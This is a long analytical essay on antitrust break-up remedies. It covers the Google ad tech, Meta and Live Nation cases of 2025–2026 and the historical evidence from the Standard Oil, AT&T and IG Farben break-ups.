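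The government asked for the sale of AdX, publication of the code that decides the final auction in DFP, and the sale of the rest of DFP if those steps failed. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Google's Final Remedy Proposal* (2025), the Department of Justice argued that the search case was different because Mehta had considered a sale of Chrome a poor fit for the offence there, while AdX was one of the products Google had monopolized. Google (2025) replied in its post-trial brief that the government had not met the burden of proof for a forced sale.

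Brinkema rejected all three requests in a two-page order on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Her full opinion became public two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed".

One of Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a break-up was that it would be too complex. Google had told her that AdX was tightly integrated with its other products, and its technology handles 55 million requests a second. AT&T's local companies were also tightly integrated with the rest of the Bell System, and separating them still took less than two years from the settlement. But AT&T had agreed to the division and drew up the plan itself, while Brinkema would have had to rely on engineers whose employer was fighting her order.

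She also criticized the government for not having a buyer. Montoya, who disagrees with the ruling, points out that interested companies did testify. They said they could not commit before examining the business, as is normal in any acquisition. Spinning AdX off to Google's stockholders, as was done in the Standard Oil and AT&T break-ups, would not have required a buyer.

Brinkema agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture to remedy illegal tying. When a company forces customers to take two products together, a judge can order it to offer them separately. That would address the tying, but she had also found that Google monopolized each of the two markets, so the argument for a sale does not depend on the tying claim alone.

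The time a break-up would take also counted against the government. After closing arguments, Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and delay any sale until well into 2028. Brinkema wrote that AI had not yet changed ad technology as much as search, but might disrupt the industry before a long break-up was finished. The appeals court had made a similar point about the computer industry in 2001. But this reasoning applies to almost any fast-changing industry, and Google's monopolies had already lasted through a decade of rapid change.

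### Six years of rules

Under Brinkema's order, AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and Google must make both products work with Prebid, a tool that lets publishers collect competing offers. Google must also give publishers more data about its auctions. The rules will apply worldwide for six years, not the fifteen the government requested, though the court can extend them if Google has not complied. Brinkema left out nearly all the provisions the government wanted against retaliation, and exempted the tool that large advertisers use to buy ad space.

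Government lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its auction software in ways too hard to detect, ABC News reported. They argued in the plaintiffs' post-trial filing that conduct rules would make the court a long-term regulator of a company with every reason to evade them. They also presented evidence that Google had replaced one unfair policy with another whenever customers objected. Brinkema gave this little weight, and wrote that the purpose of a structural remedy is not to guarantee that a company will have no incentive to break the law again.

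Greene had treated similar evidence about AT&T as a reason to separate its businesses. But AT&T had accepted that break-up, and reviewing a break-up the company has accepted is easier than imposing one.

The Justice Department called the ad tech order a significant victory but left open an appeal over the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

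### The European Commission's different view

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over much the same conduct. PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* quotes the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, as saying that "at this stage" a structural remedy, such as selling part of the business, appeared to be the only effective one. In its decision, published in January 2026, the Commission said Google has a structural conflict of interest because it runs the exchange while also acting for buyers and sellers on it. The Commission also saw a special risk that Google would offend again, as Crofts (2026) reported in *Google's adtech structure holds 'special risk' of reoffending, EU antitrust decision says*.

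The Commission's reasoning is therefore based on Google's future incentives, whereas the American causation test considers how much the offence contributed to the monopoly. European law also limits the Commission, which may impose a structural remedy only if no conduct rule would be equally effective, or if any equally effective rule would burden the company more than the structural remedy would.

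The Commission had not ordered a sale by September 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing a plan Google had submitted ten months earlier, and that the companies behind the complaint privately no longer expected a break-up. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, argues that conduct rules will leave regulators dealing with workarounds for a decade. Its concern is reasonable, but the Commission now has to choose between accepting that risk and ordering the break-up of an American company after an American judge refused to order one.

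### Meta wins before the question of remedy

The FTC wanted to make Meta, the owner of Facebook, sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook had bought them in 2012 and 2014 to eliminate potential competitors. Both had been separate companies, so a break-up would have had a natural dividing line. But on 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove Meta was a monopolist, so he never had to consider a remedy.

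The FTC sued under a law aimed at present or imminent violations, so Boasberg held that it had to show that Meta had monopoly power now, whether or not it had in the past. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. By the trial, Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from strangers, much as TikTok users do. When TikTok was unavailable, many of its users switched to Meta's apps. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and Meta's apps competed in the same market, and that Meta's share of it was too small for a monopoly.

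The FTC appealed in January 2026. In September, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that the American agencies had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

### What a government now has to prove

Under these rulings, a government that wants a break-up should sue early. It needs a market definition that will still hold when the judge decides, which may be five years later, and evidence that the company's illegal conduct contributed substantially to its market position. The parts it wants split off should be either what the company monopolized or what it used to break the law. It also needs engineers who can explain how to separate those parts and, for a sale, a buyer willing to commit. Even then, the judge may prefer to restrict the company's conduct unless the government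 can show that restrictions would fail.

Neither the Sherman Act nor the Supreme Court requires a court to identify a buyer before ordering a break-up, and United Shoe suggests that judges cannot keep relying on rules that have not worked. The D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could therefore make break-ups easier without Congress changing the law. For now, the best proof that conduct rules will fail is that a court has already tried them on the same company and they failed. The government could accept such rules and return later to ask for a break-up, as it did with United Shoe. It sued that company in 1947 and was still fighting over the remedy in 1968.

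## Political will: who starts, settles and abandons cases

The government argued for a break-up in both Google cases until a judge refused. A government can also give up before a judge decides. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled its case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, a week into the trial. More than 30 states continued the case and won.

Officials show political will by filing and funding a suit that asks for a break-up, turning down settlements that leave the company whole, and appealing if they lose. Settling does not by itself show a lack of will. The 1982 settlement with AT&T broke up the company, although the 1956 settlement had left it whole.

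### Cases that outlast a presidency

| Case | President when filed | President when it ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Theodore Roosevelt, 1906 | William Howard Taft, 1911 | Broken up |
| AT&T, first suit | Harry Truman, 1949 | Dwight Eisenhower, 1956 | Left whole |
| AT&T, second suit | Gerald Ford, 1974 | Ronald Reagan, 1982 | Broken up |
| Microsoft | Bill Clinton, 1998 | George W. Bush, 2001 | Left whole |
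| Google search | Donald Trump, 2020 | On appeal in Trump's second term | Left whole so far |

All five cases passed from one president to another. The four that have ended took between three and a half and just over seven years to reach a settlement or a final ruling. A presidential term lasts four years, so a president who wants a break-up will usually need a successor to finish it. The successor gets little credit for starting the case and can end it with a single decision.

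A change of party does not necessarily end a case. The second AT&T suit and the Google search case both passed from a Republican administration to a Democratic one and back. In the Google case, administrations of both parties asked for the sale of Chrome before the government dropped that request on appeal. The two suits that ended with the company intact both passed from a Democratic administration to a Republican one, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and in Microsoft's case the appeals court had cancelled the break-up order before the new administration stopped seeking one.

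### The case against Live Nation

Live Nation organizes and finances concert tours and controls many of the venues where they take place. In 2010 it merged with Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller. The Justice Department allowed the merger under a consent decree that barred the company from retaliating against venues that chose another ticket seller. In 2020 the department extended the decree after accusing Live Nation of repeatedly violating it.

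The Justice Department sued in May 2024 to separate Live Nation and Ticketmaster, and 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the suit, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. Live Nation controls many of the tours that concert venues need, so a venue that drops Ticketmaster risks losing shows. The government told the judge that venues that had switched lost about five Live Nation concerts a year, worth about $1.5 million in revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Freezes Out Venues That Ditch Ticketmaster, US Says* (2026). SeatGeek, a rival ticket seller, offered venues "retaliation insurance" against such losses.

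At first the new Trump administration seemed likely to continue the case against Live Nation. In March 2025 the president signed an executive order against ticket scalping and exploitative pricing. On 23 January 2026 the Justice Department was still telling Judge Arun Subramanian that the company should be broken up.

On 18 February Subramanian threw out the claims about concert promotion and venue booking, but kept those about ticketing and large amphitheatres for the jury. Live Nation argued that this ruled out a break-up. The government had argued that a promotion monopoly and a ticketing monopoly supported each other, and the promotion monopoly was no longer part of the case. On 27 February the judge turned down the company's requests to reconsider his ruling and to let it appeal before the trial, according to the list of filings in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff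 States v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. and Ticketmaster L.L.C*.

The trial opened in New York on 2 March. Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, was due to testify on 5 March but spent that day in Washington signing a secret agreement with the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Secret Deal to Avoid Ticketmaster Breakup Spurs Frantic Week* (2026). The judge learned of it the following week. He called it "mind boggling" that the government's own trial lawyers had also learned of it only then, according to CP24's *Trump spoke with Live Nation CEO shortly before surprise U.S. DOJ settlement* (2026).

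Subramanian ordered the states to hold settlement talks with the company, but only six accepted the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Faces 'Fed Up' States After 16 Years of Battles* (2026). The other 33 and the District of Columbia resumed the trial on 16 March. They included Texas and Florida as well as California and New York.

On 15 April the jury unanimously found for the states on every claim. It decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolized large amphitheatres and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use it as their promoter. The jurors put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law automatically triples to $5.16 (Houghton 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

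### Whether the settlement was a good one

Under the settlement, Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster but give up 13 venues. It would limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15 percent in its own amphitheatres, and let outside promoters sell up to half their tickets through rival platforms. It would also create a $280 million fund for the states' financial claims. The decree against retaliation would run for another eight years.

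The department's main defence of the settlement is speed. It told the court that it had weighed the time, expense and risk of finishing the trial and any appeals. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, promised "real reform, real accountability, today". The department also points out that the settlement covers concert promotion and venue booking, for which a verdict could not have led to any remedy because the judge had thrown out those claims. Complete Music Update's *US Department Of Justice defends its Live Nation settlement* (2026) sets out both arguments.

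The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Live Nation's DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* added that the states would be certain to get their money and that Live Nation would face a $5 million fine for each violation. The jury later sided with the states, but nobody knew that in March, so a guaranteed result had some value. But the settlement has not been quick, and in late November, more than eight months after the signing, it was still on hold while the judge reviewed it.

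Critics mostly doubt that the settlement would change much. AEG, which competes with Live Nation in promotion and ticketing, estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held each year at major venues. It also estimates that the settlement would open only about 170 more events to rivals, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). Those rivals would also have to connect to Ticketmaster's systems, which could let Ticketmaster charge them for the connection and perhaps see their commercial data.

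AEG would gain from a break-up, so its estimates need checking. Its other main objection is easier to verify. AEG (2026) told the department that the decrees of 2010 and 2020 had shown the limits of conduct rules and how hard violations are to detect. Live Nation had been under such rules for most of the period the trial covered, yet the jury found that it had monopolized two markets. Neither Google case offered comparable evidence that conduct rules had already failed. The settlement relies heavily on the same kind of rules, though it adds some that the earlier decrees lacked.

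### The company and the White House

The Tunney Act requires a company that settles a government antitrust case to disclose its contacts with officials about the settlement. In June 2026 Live Nation disclosed that Rapino had spoken with President Trump in February. The company said the status of the suit had come up, but that they had discussed no substantive settlement terms. It also disclosed that lawyers from the White House counsel's office had attended the 5 March meeting where the two sides completed the deal. According to Houghton, an amended filing on 22 October revealed further White House contacts.

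In October 2025 Live Nation made its case to Justice Department officials with the help of Kellyanne Conway, who had managed Trump's 2016 campaign, and Ric Grenell, a Live Nation board member who also ran the Kennedy Center, the national arts centre in Washington. In December it handed its settlement talks to lawyers from a firm that was also representing Trump in two appeals. In February 2026, senior officials pushed out Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, who favoured aggressive enforcement.

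The Wall Street Journal went further and reported that Trump had told the department to settle. Its reporter Rebecca Ballhaus described the findings in a PBS interview, *How Trump intervened in the DOJ case against Live Nation*. By her account, Trump had invited Rapino to the Oval Office to talk about bookings at the Kennedy Center and asked in passing how the case was going. Rapino replied that talks had failed and the trial would start on Monday, and Trump then called the department.

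A department spokesperson called the Journal's account "in material respects categorically false" but did not tell PBS which parts were wrong. Live Nation responded that a company that cannot get a meeting with the Antitrust Division has every right to appeal to more senior officials.

Political pressure seems to be at least part of the reason for the settlement. The company's own filing establishes that the conversation took place and that White House lawyers helped to complete the settlement, but the claim that Trump ordered it depends on the Journal's sources. The February ruling could innocently explain the decision to settle, since it had weakened the government's case and made a break-up harder to justify. However, the states took the same narrowed case to the same jury and won on every claim. It is also hard to see why officials would hide an ordinary reassessment of the evidence from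 the lawyers presenting it. In 1981 much of Reagan's cabinet wanted the AT&T case dropped, but he left the decision to the head of the Antitrust Division.

### What the judge still has to decide

As of 24 November 2026, Subramanian had not ruled on the settlement or on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Houghton expected rulings on those requests by the end of the year. If the verdict stands, a non-jury trial on the remedy could begin in February 2027.

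The Justice Department argues that the judge must approve its settlement with Live Nation if it is "within the range of acceptability", even if he would have ordered more. A bipartisan group of attorneys general has asked him for details of the negotiations, according to Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*. He can reject the deal, but he can't make the department argue for a break-up. The states could still ask for one if he approved the deal, so the remedy trial matters more to Ticketmaster's future than his decision on the settlement.

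The states' proposal, filed in May by the New York Attorney General's Office (2026), would require Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster and enough of its large amphitheatres to end its monopoly in that market. It would also limit Live Nation's return to ticketing and give an independent monitor access to the company's records. The states rely on the Supreme Court's United Shoe ruling that a judge must end an illegal monopoly.

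Live Nation can repeat its argument that separating Ticketmaster would serve no purpose if the company has no monopoly in concert promotion. One answer is that an independent Ticketmaster would have no concerts to withhold from a venue that switched to a rival. Ticketmaster was a separate company until 2010, so the judge has a clearer place to divide the business than there was with Google's advertising exchange. Live Nation plans to appeal, so a break-up order would probably not take effect before 2028.

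### Does economic power buy political protection?

Live Nation's access to the White House is one example of a more general danger. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales called it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Renaissance Florence. A company uses its money to gain political influence, then uses that influence to protect the market power that earned the money. The essay explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

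*Political Power and Market Power*, by the economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, combines records of American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign contributions. Mergers were associated with higher spending on lobbying, while the evidence for a link with contributions was weaker. One likely reason is that competitors share the benefit of a favourable rule, so each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. A merged company keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to pay.

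That result is an association, and companies expanding for some other reason might both merge more and lobby more. It also covers only what companies spent on lobbying, so it doesn't show what they gained from it. A company could lobby heavily and still face a suit, as Google did.

In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022) asked who had wanted American enforcement to weaken after the 1960s. Using several new datasets, they found no sign that voters had demanded it. Unelected regulators and judges had weakened enforcement, and few of them had expressed doubts about antitrust law at their confirmation hearings. The study concludes that big business appears to have exercised influence behind the scenes.

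The usual explanation for the decline in antitrust enforcement is that officials and judges sincerely came to agree with scholars associated with the University of Chicago, who argued from the late 1960s that enforcement was incoherent and harmful. Lancieri and Zingales (2022) reject this explanation in *The Political Economy of the Decline in Antitrust Enforcement*. In the full study, they and Posner found little evidence that academic ideas mattered except where those ideas suited big business. But in another version of the paper, Lancieri and colleagues allowed that intellectual currents had played a part, as had the growing gap between private and government pay. A wide pay gap gives officials a reason to avoid offending companies or law firms that might later hire them.

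The AT&T case is evidence that ideas can matter even when they hurt a powerful company. Baxter pursued it because of his economic theory. If he had simply been serving big business, he would have had little reason to fight much of the cabinet over it.

Responding to the study, the law professor Eleanor Fox praised what it revealed about corporate influence but disputed its suggestion that judges and regulators had been insincere when they promised to uphold antitrust law. A nominee could honestly support the law and also believe that it called for fewer cases. The lack of public demand therefore shows that voters didn't choose weaker enforcement, but not how much of the change resulted from business spending.

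### Why it helps to have several enforcers

The Justice Department settled its case against Live Nation in March 2026. If it had been the only plaintiff, the case would probably have ended then without a verdict. But Live Nation also needed the agreement of 34 more attorneys general from both parties, most of whom answer to their own voters, and they refused when it offered them the same terms.

States were much weaker enforcers in the 1890s, when Ohio could punish Standard Oil only under its own law and within its own borders. The states suing Live Nation are using federal law in a federal court, whose orders apply nationwide. They can also ask for a break-up, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1990, in California's challenge to a supermarket merger, that a court may order divestiture at the request of a state or a private plaintiff.

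The states still depended on the Justice Department for much of their case, and without its earlier work they would have found it much harder to bring one of this size. It had investigated Live Nation for years and prepared the trial with them. When the department left the case, the states hired a private lawyer, Jeffrey Kessler, to lead it in court, as Crowell & Moring's *AGs Win Over Live Nation Leaves DOJ Watching From the Side* describes. The Microsoft case is another reason for caution, because the states that rejected that settlement did not seek a break-up.

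Private plaintiffs and other agencies also put pressure on companies. Concertgoers have a class action against Live Nation set for trial in July 2027. The FTC is also still suing the company over hidden fees and ticket brokers who used software to get around purchase limits, so a government can give up one case against a company while continuing another. But the FTC's suit is about consumer protection, and neither it nor large damages in the class action would separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation.

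Foreign authorities are the hardest for an American company to influence through Washington. The European Commission, for example, reached its own view of Google's advertising business. Foreign officials have less reason to fear an American president's displeasure, but their governments may fear his response on trade or defence. A foreign authority may also find it difficult to break up a company whose headquarters, engineers and main assets are in the United States.

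The states' political will also has to last. Appeals are likely to continue into 2028, so some of the attorneys general who won the verdict may leave office before a court can enforce a break-up. Their successors would then have to decide whether to keep paying for the case.

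## Whether the break-ups dispersed power

A break-up can change who owns the parts of a company, who controls them, whether they compete, and how much their industry innovates. One of these can change without the others. After the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T, for example, each new company had its own managers, but the old stockholders at first owned all of them.

The table compares those two cases with IG Farben, a German chemical company that the Allied powers divided after the Second World War.

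| | Standard Oil, 1911 | AT&T, 1984 | IG Farben, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Same stockholders at first | Same stockholders at first | Same stockholders at first |
| Control | Separate managers, same large owners | Separate managers with conflicting business interests | Separate managers |
| Competition | At first mostly from outsiders | More in equipment and long distance, little in local service | Three large companies with overlapping products, but no all-out rivalry |
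| Innovation | Probably rose | Rose | Rose |

### Standard Oil's owners after 1911

Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million when the Supreme Court ruled against his company in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. Theodore Roosevelt, whose administration had brought the case, joked that Wall Street was praying, "give us another dissolution".

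Shared owners can weaken competition even between companies with separate managers. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone owns 10 percent of each of two neighbouring refiners. The first cuts its prices and earns an extra $1 million, while the second loses $3 million. A person with 10 percent of the first refiner alone would gain $100,000, but the owner of both stakes loses $200,000. Large stockholders in both companies would therefore prefer their managers to leave each other's customers alone. (Copies of one AI model running several companies might raise a similar problem.)

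The 1911 decree did not require anyone to sell shares, so common ownership faded only as stockholders sold or died. Crandall writes that common ownership limited the companies' independence "for a time". The Rockefeller family still had influence in 1929, when John D. Rockefeller Jr. led a stockholders' revolt that removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. He objected to the chairman's conduct in a political scandal, but he could have used the same power against a chairman who cut prices.

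### What the share price can show

Economists have used Standard's share price to find out whether investors expected the break-up to hurt the company. The method, called an event study, compares how a share performed when news arrived with how it would normally have performed. Most shares tend to rise and fall with the market, so the researcher first estimates that relationship from earlier months:

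r = α + βR + u

Here r is the share's return in a given month, R is the return on the whole market, and u is the part of r that the market does not explain. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 5 percent, the model predicts that the share will rise by 6 percent. If the share rises by only 2 percent, its abnormal return is minus 4 percent, and the researcher attributes the shortfall to that month's news about the company.

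Crandall calculated this for Standard. The abnormal return was minus 10.9 percent in the month the government sued, minus 3.8 percent in the month the company lost in the lower court, and minus 2.0 percent in the month it lost in the Supreme Court. Some of the earlier losses soon faded, and the total loss over the months following the three events was about 8 percent, which is small for a company about to lose its monopoly.

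In *Titan Agonistes* (2004), Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues found no statistically significant abnormal returns around the main events in the Standard Oil case. They also tested other explanations for Rockefeller's gains and found them inadequate. They concluded that the market had not reacted to the news because investors expected the remedy to fail.

That is one possible reading, but "no significant abnormal returns" means only that any change was too small to distinguish from the share's usual ups and downs, so the test could have missed a real loss of several percent. Investors may also have expected the ruling, since the government had already won in the lower court. In that case, the price would already have reflected the ruling by May 1911. Investors may also have expected the separate companies to be better run, which would have offset some of the lost monopoly profit.

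Share prices also measure what stockholders expect to earn, not what customers pay. The event studies are therefore consistent with the view that the break-up was ineffective, but they cannot prove it. Rockefeller's fortune is even weaker evidence, because it grew over two and a half years in which many other things happened in the oil business. The Cato article, though critical of the break-up, says the source of his gains needs more research.

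### Control and competition in the oil industry

The break-up changed who made at least one important decision. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, was working on thermal cracking, a high-temperature process that more than doubled the share of crude oil that refiners could turn into gasoline. Standard's headquarters thought it "foolhardy" to build the process at full scale. Burton got permission only after the Indiana company became independent, and the other successors later copied him. The Cato article, which takes this story from the historian Daniel Yergin, concludes that big companies can be as resistant to change as government departments. The story also supports the break-up, since the Indiana company's managers could approve the project once they no longer answered to headquarters.

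Competition among the successors developed more slowly. Crandall points out that the decree created ten refining companies that were far apart and unlikely to compete soon. Each kept whatever assets it held in 1911. Standard of California had extensive pipelines and marketing facilities, for example, while Standard of Kansas had neither.

Crandall credits companies outside the Standard group, such as Gulf and Texaco, with most of the competition. The Standard companies' share of American refining fell from 82 percent in 1899 to 64 percent in 1911 and 50 percent in 1920. By his calculation, the share shrank by 2.0 percent a year before the break-up and 2.7 percent a year afterwards, so the old trend largely continued. In the East, their share fell only from 80 percent in 1911 to 78 percent in 1920.

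These figures are a good measure of how the successors as a group fared against outsiders, but they count the successors as one company. Ten refiners that together hold half the market have less power than a single company with the same share, provided that they act independently. The successors were evidently doing so by the 1930s, when several of them went to court to stop Standard Oil of New Jersey from using its Esso brand in their territories, because the name sounded like the initials of Standard Oil.

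Crandall also tested whether the break-up affected the production and price of crude oil between 1889 and 1917, after allowing for influences such as economic growth and the new western oil fields. He found no benefit, and production may have been slightly lower than expected. The test covers only six years after the break-up, most of them during the First World War. It also uses crude oil because he lacked annual prices for gasoline and kerosene, the products most customers bought.

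There is some evidence that innovation increased. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9 percent after the break-up, compared with similar technologies. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, is 5.3 to 24.6 percent. But pre-1910 patent records lack detail, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related technologies from patents granted between 1931 and 1940 that had the word "oil" in the title or the owner's name. This method could favour technologies that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of cars.

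### AT&T's local companies change suppliers

The AT&T break-up had a quicker effect on control. The Bell System bought 92 percent of its telecommunications equipment from Western Electric in 1982. By 1986, two years after the local companies became independent, that share had fallen to 58 percent. Watzinger and Schnitzer, who take these numbers from a study by the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, add that the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

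The local companies changed suppliers even though they at first had the same stockholders as Western Electric's parent, AT&T. Unlike Standard Oil, AT&T had about three million stockholders and no equivalent of Rockefeller, so nobody could tell all the managers what to do. Another difference is that the local companies were now AT&T's customers, so they gained from buying cheaper telephone switches, whoever made them.

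Households saw less change, because each regional company kept its local monopoly.

### How the break-up affected telephone inventions

Many people feared that the break-up would damage Bell Laboratories and slow American research. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this by comparing inventions in telecommunications with inventions in similar fields that the break-up should not have affected.

They sorted patents with the Patent Office's own classification, which divides broad areas of technology into narrow fields. A field counted as affected if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, before the government sued. The other fields in the same area served as the comparison. In digital transmission, for example, detecting and preventing errors counted as an affected field because Bell had 45 patents in it, while secret communication, where Bell had only one,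 was a comparison field. There were 232 affected fields and 6,144 comparison fields across 75 areas.

The estimate is the difference between two changes:

effect = (change in affected fields) − (change in comparison fields)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that raised patenting in both groups, such as a growing economy. The method assumes that patenting in the two groups would otherwise have kept growing in step. It had done so from 1970 until the settlement in 1982, which makes the assumption plausible.

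From 1982 to 1990, after the settlement, patenting in the affected fields was 19.0 percent higher than expected from the comparison (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 31.1 percent). That is 14.2 extra patents a year in each of the 75 areas, or 1,065 a year in total, equal to 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors.

Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. About 37 percent of it came from firms with no earlier patents, and the rest came from firms that already had some, mostly in the same area of technology. This suggests that capable competitors already existed and had been waiting for a market. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The number of narrow subfields with at least one new patent rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison group.

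Something else might have caused the increase. In 1982 Congress set up a new appeals court for patent cases, which may have made filing more attractive. But companies could have filed more patents without spending more on research, and research spending at telecommunications companies unrelated to Bell rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983. Software patents also became easier to obtain from 1981, but without software and data patents the increase was still 16.1 percent.

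It is harder to rule out that engineers moved into telecommunications from the comparison fields. The method would count their move as a gain, although the country might have had no more inventions overall.

### Bell's own research

The Bell System and its successors did patent less. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the fall using synthetic control, which here meant comparing Bell with a weighted mix of other companies. The mix that most closely matched Bell's patent counts up to 1981 was 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. After that, the Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the mix (95 percent confidence interval 67 to 148), a fall equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. The overall increase of 1,065 already takes this fall into account.

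Bell's most important work did not suffer in the same way. The company's successors filed about 16 more high-impact patents (those that later patents cited unusually often) a year than a similar comparison predicted. Research done at Bell Laboratories between 1982 and 1990 also led to four Nobel Prizes.

These estimates are less reliable than the main result because they depend on a comparison for a single firm. IBM made up nearly half of the imaginary Bell used in that comparison, and the government dropped its suit against IBM on the day AT&T settled. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison would overstate Bell's decline.

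Before the break-up, Bell sometimes held back its own inventions. A Bell Laboratories engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record them. If AT&T had faced competitors, one of them might have sold an answering machine first.

### What patents fail to measure

A patent shows that someone disclosed a new and useful idea, but not whether anyone bought the product, telephone calls became cheaper or the service was good. Companies also keep some inventions secret and patent others mainly to obstruct competitors.

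Patent counts also don't show who profited. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988. Some of the business that Western Electric lost went to foreign manufacturers, which helped American customers but hurt American factories. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave that trade-off for other researchers to study.

These studies also leave out political influence, which worried Standard's critics at least as much as the price of kerosene did. A break-up might reduce that influence by leaving each company with less money to spend, or it might produce several companies that lobby for the same things.

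The patent evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that the AT&T break-up let more companies develop new telephone technology. That still dispersed power in an important way, because Bell's managers had previously decided which ideas reached the network.

### Would a rule have been enough?

Crandall examined nine major monopolization cases and concluded that most of the break-ups had failed. He found very little evidence that they had increased competition and output or lowered prices, except in AT&T's case. He still called the AT&T break-up "overkill" because he thought an equal-access rule would have been enough.

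He reasoned that because break-ups are expensive and disruptive, their supporters should have to show large benefits. That standard is sensible when deciding whether to order a break-up. But for cases 50 to 90 years old, the evidence is often too thin to show a benefit even if there was one, as he partly acknowledged. His survey supports the claim that the benefits are unproven better than the claim that there were none.

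In response to his argument about AT&T, Watzinger and Schnitzer say that the FCC had tried such rules for decades. Their data support this response. The FCC had begun to open both the equipment and long-distance markets by 1969, but patenting in Bell's fields grew no faster than in the comparison fields until 1982.

Crandall could answer that the FCC's rules were weak and badly enforced, and that stricter rules might have worked. The study cannot rule that out, because the 1982 decree's break-up and equal-access rule took effect together. However, the change in equipment purchases suggests that the break-up had an effect of its own, because it removed the local managers' reasons to favour Western Electric.

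### The milder remedy of 1956

The 1956 settlement that left the Bell System whole is a useful test of a milder remedy. It made Bell license its existing patents without charge, and later ones for a reasonable fee. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of US patents in force. About 42 percent of the freely licensed patents concerned telecommunications, and the rest were useful mainly in industries the settlement barred Bell from entering.

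*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, since inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on. Citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000, over the first five years. They rose by 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, compared with about 6 percent among large, older companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, which grew out of Bell's invention of the transistor.

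But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. A manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the licences did not bring it customers, because the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. In the final version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) confirmed this pattern and found that the increase elsewhere lasted.

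The economist Richard Langlois argues in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (2024) that popular accounts give antitrust too much credit for stopping large firms from obstructing innovation. The 1956 settlement partly supports his argument, since its benefits came in industries the case was not about.

It doesn't directly refute Crandall, because he proposed equal access to the network rather than free patents. But it shows that a remedy can work well and still leave the original monopoly untouched. Google's search case could turn out the same way, since Google must share data with its competitors but can still outbid them for default positions.

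### IG Farben: a break-up under military occupation

IG Farben is a useful comparison because it was broken up horizontally. It formed in 1925, when Germany's leading chemical companies merged, and became the largest chemical company in the world. It was vital to Germany's effort in the Second World War and used slave labour, including at a plant it was building at Auschwitz. The Allies confiscated its property in 1945.

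American officials wanted to divide IG Farben into a large number of companies. Müller, in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, explains that they hoped to establish a democratic state independent of German business influence. Their aim was more openly political than in any of the American cases. But as the Cold War set in, each Western power became protective of the factories in its own occupation zone. By 1952 there were three large successors and about a dozen smaller ones. The large ones were BASF in the French zone, Bayer in the British and Hoechst in the American.

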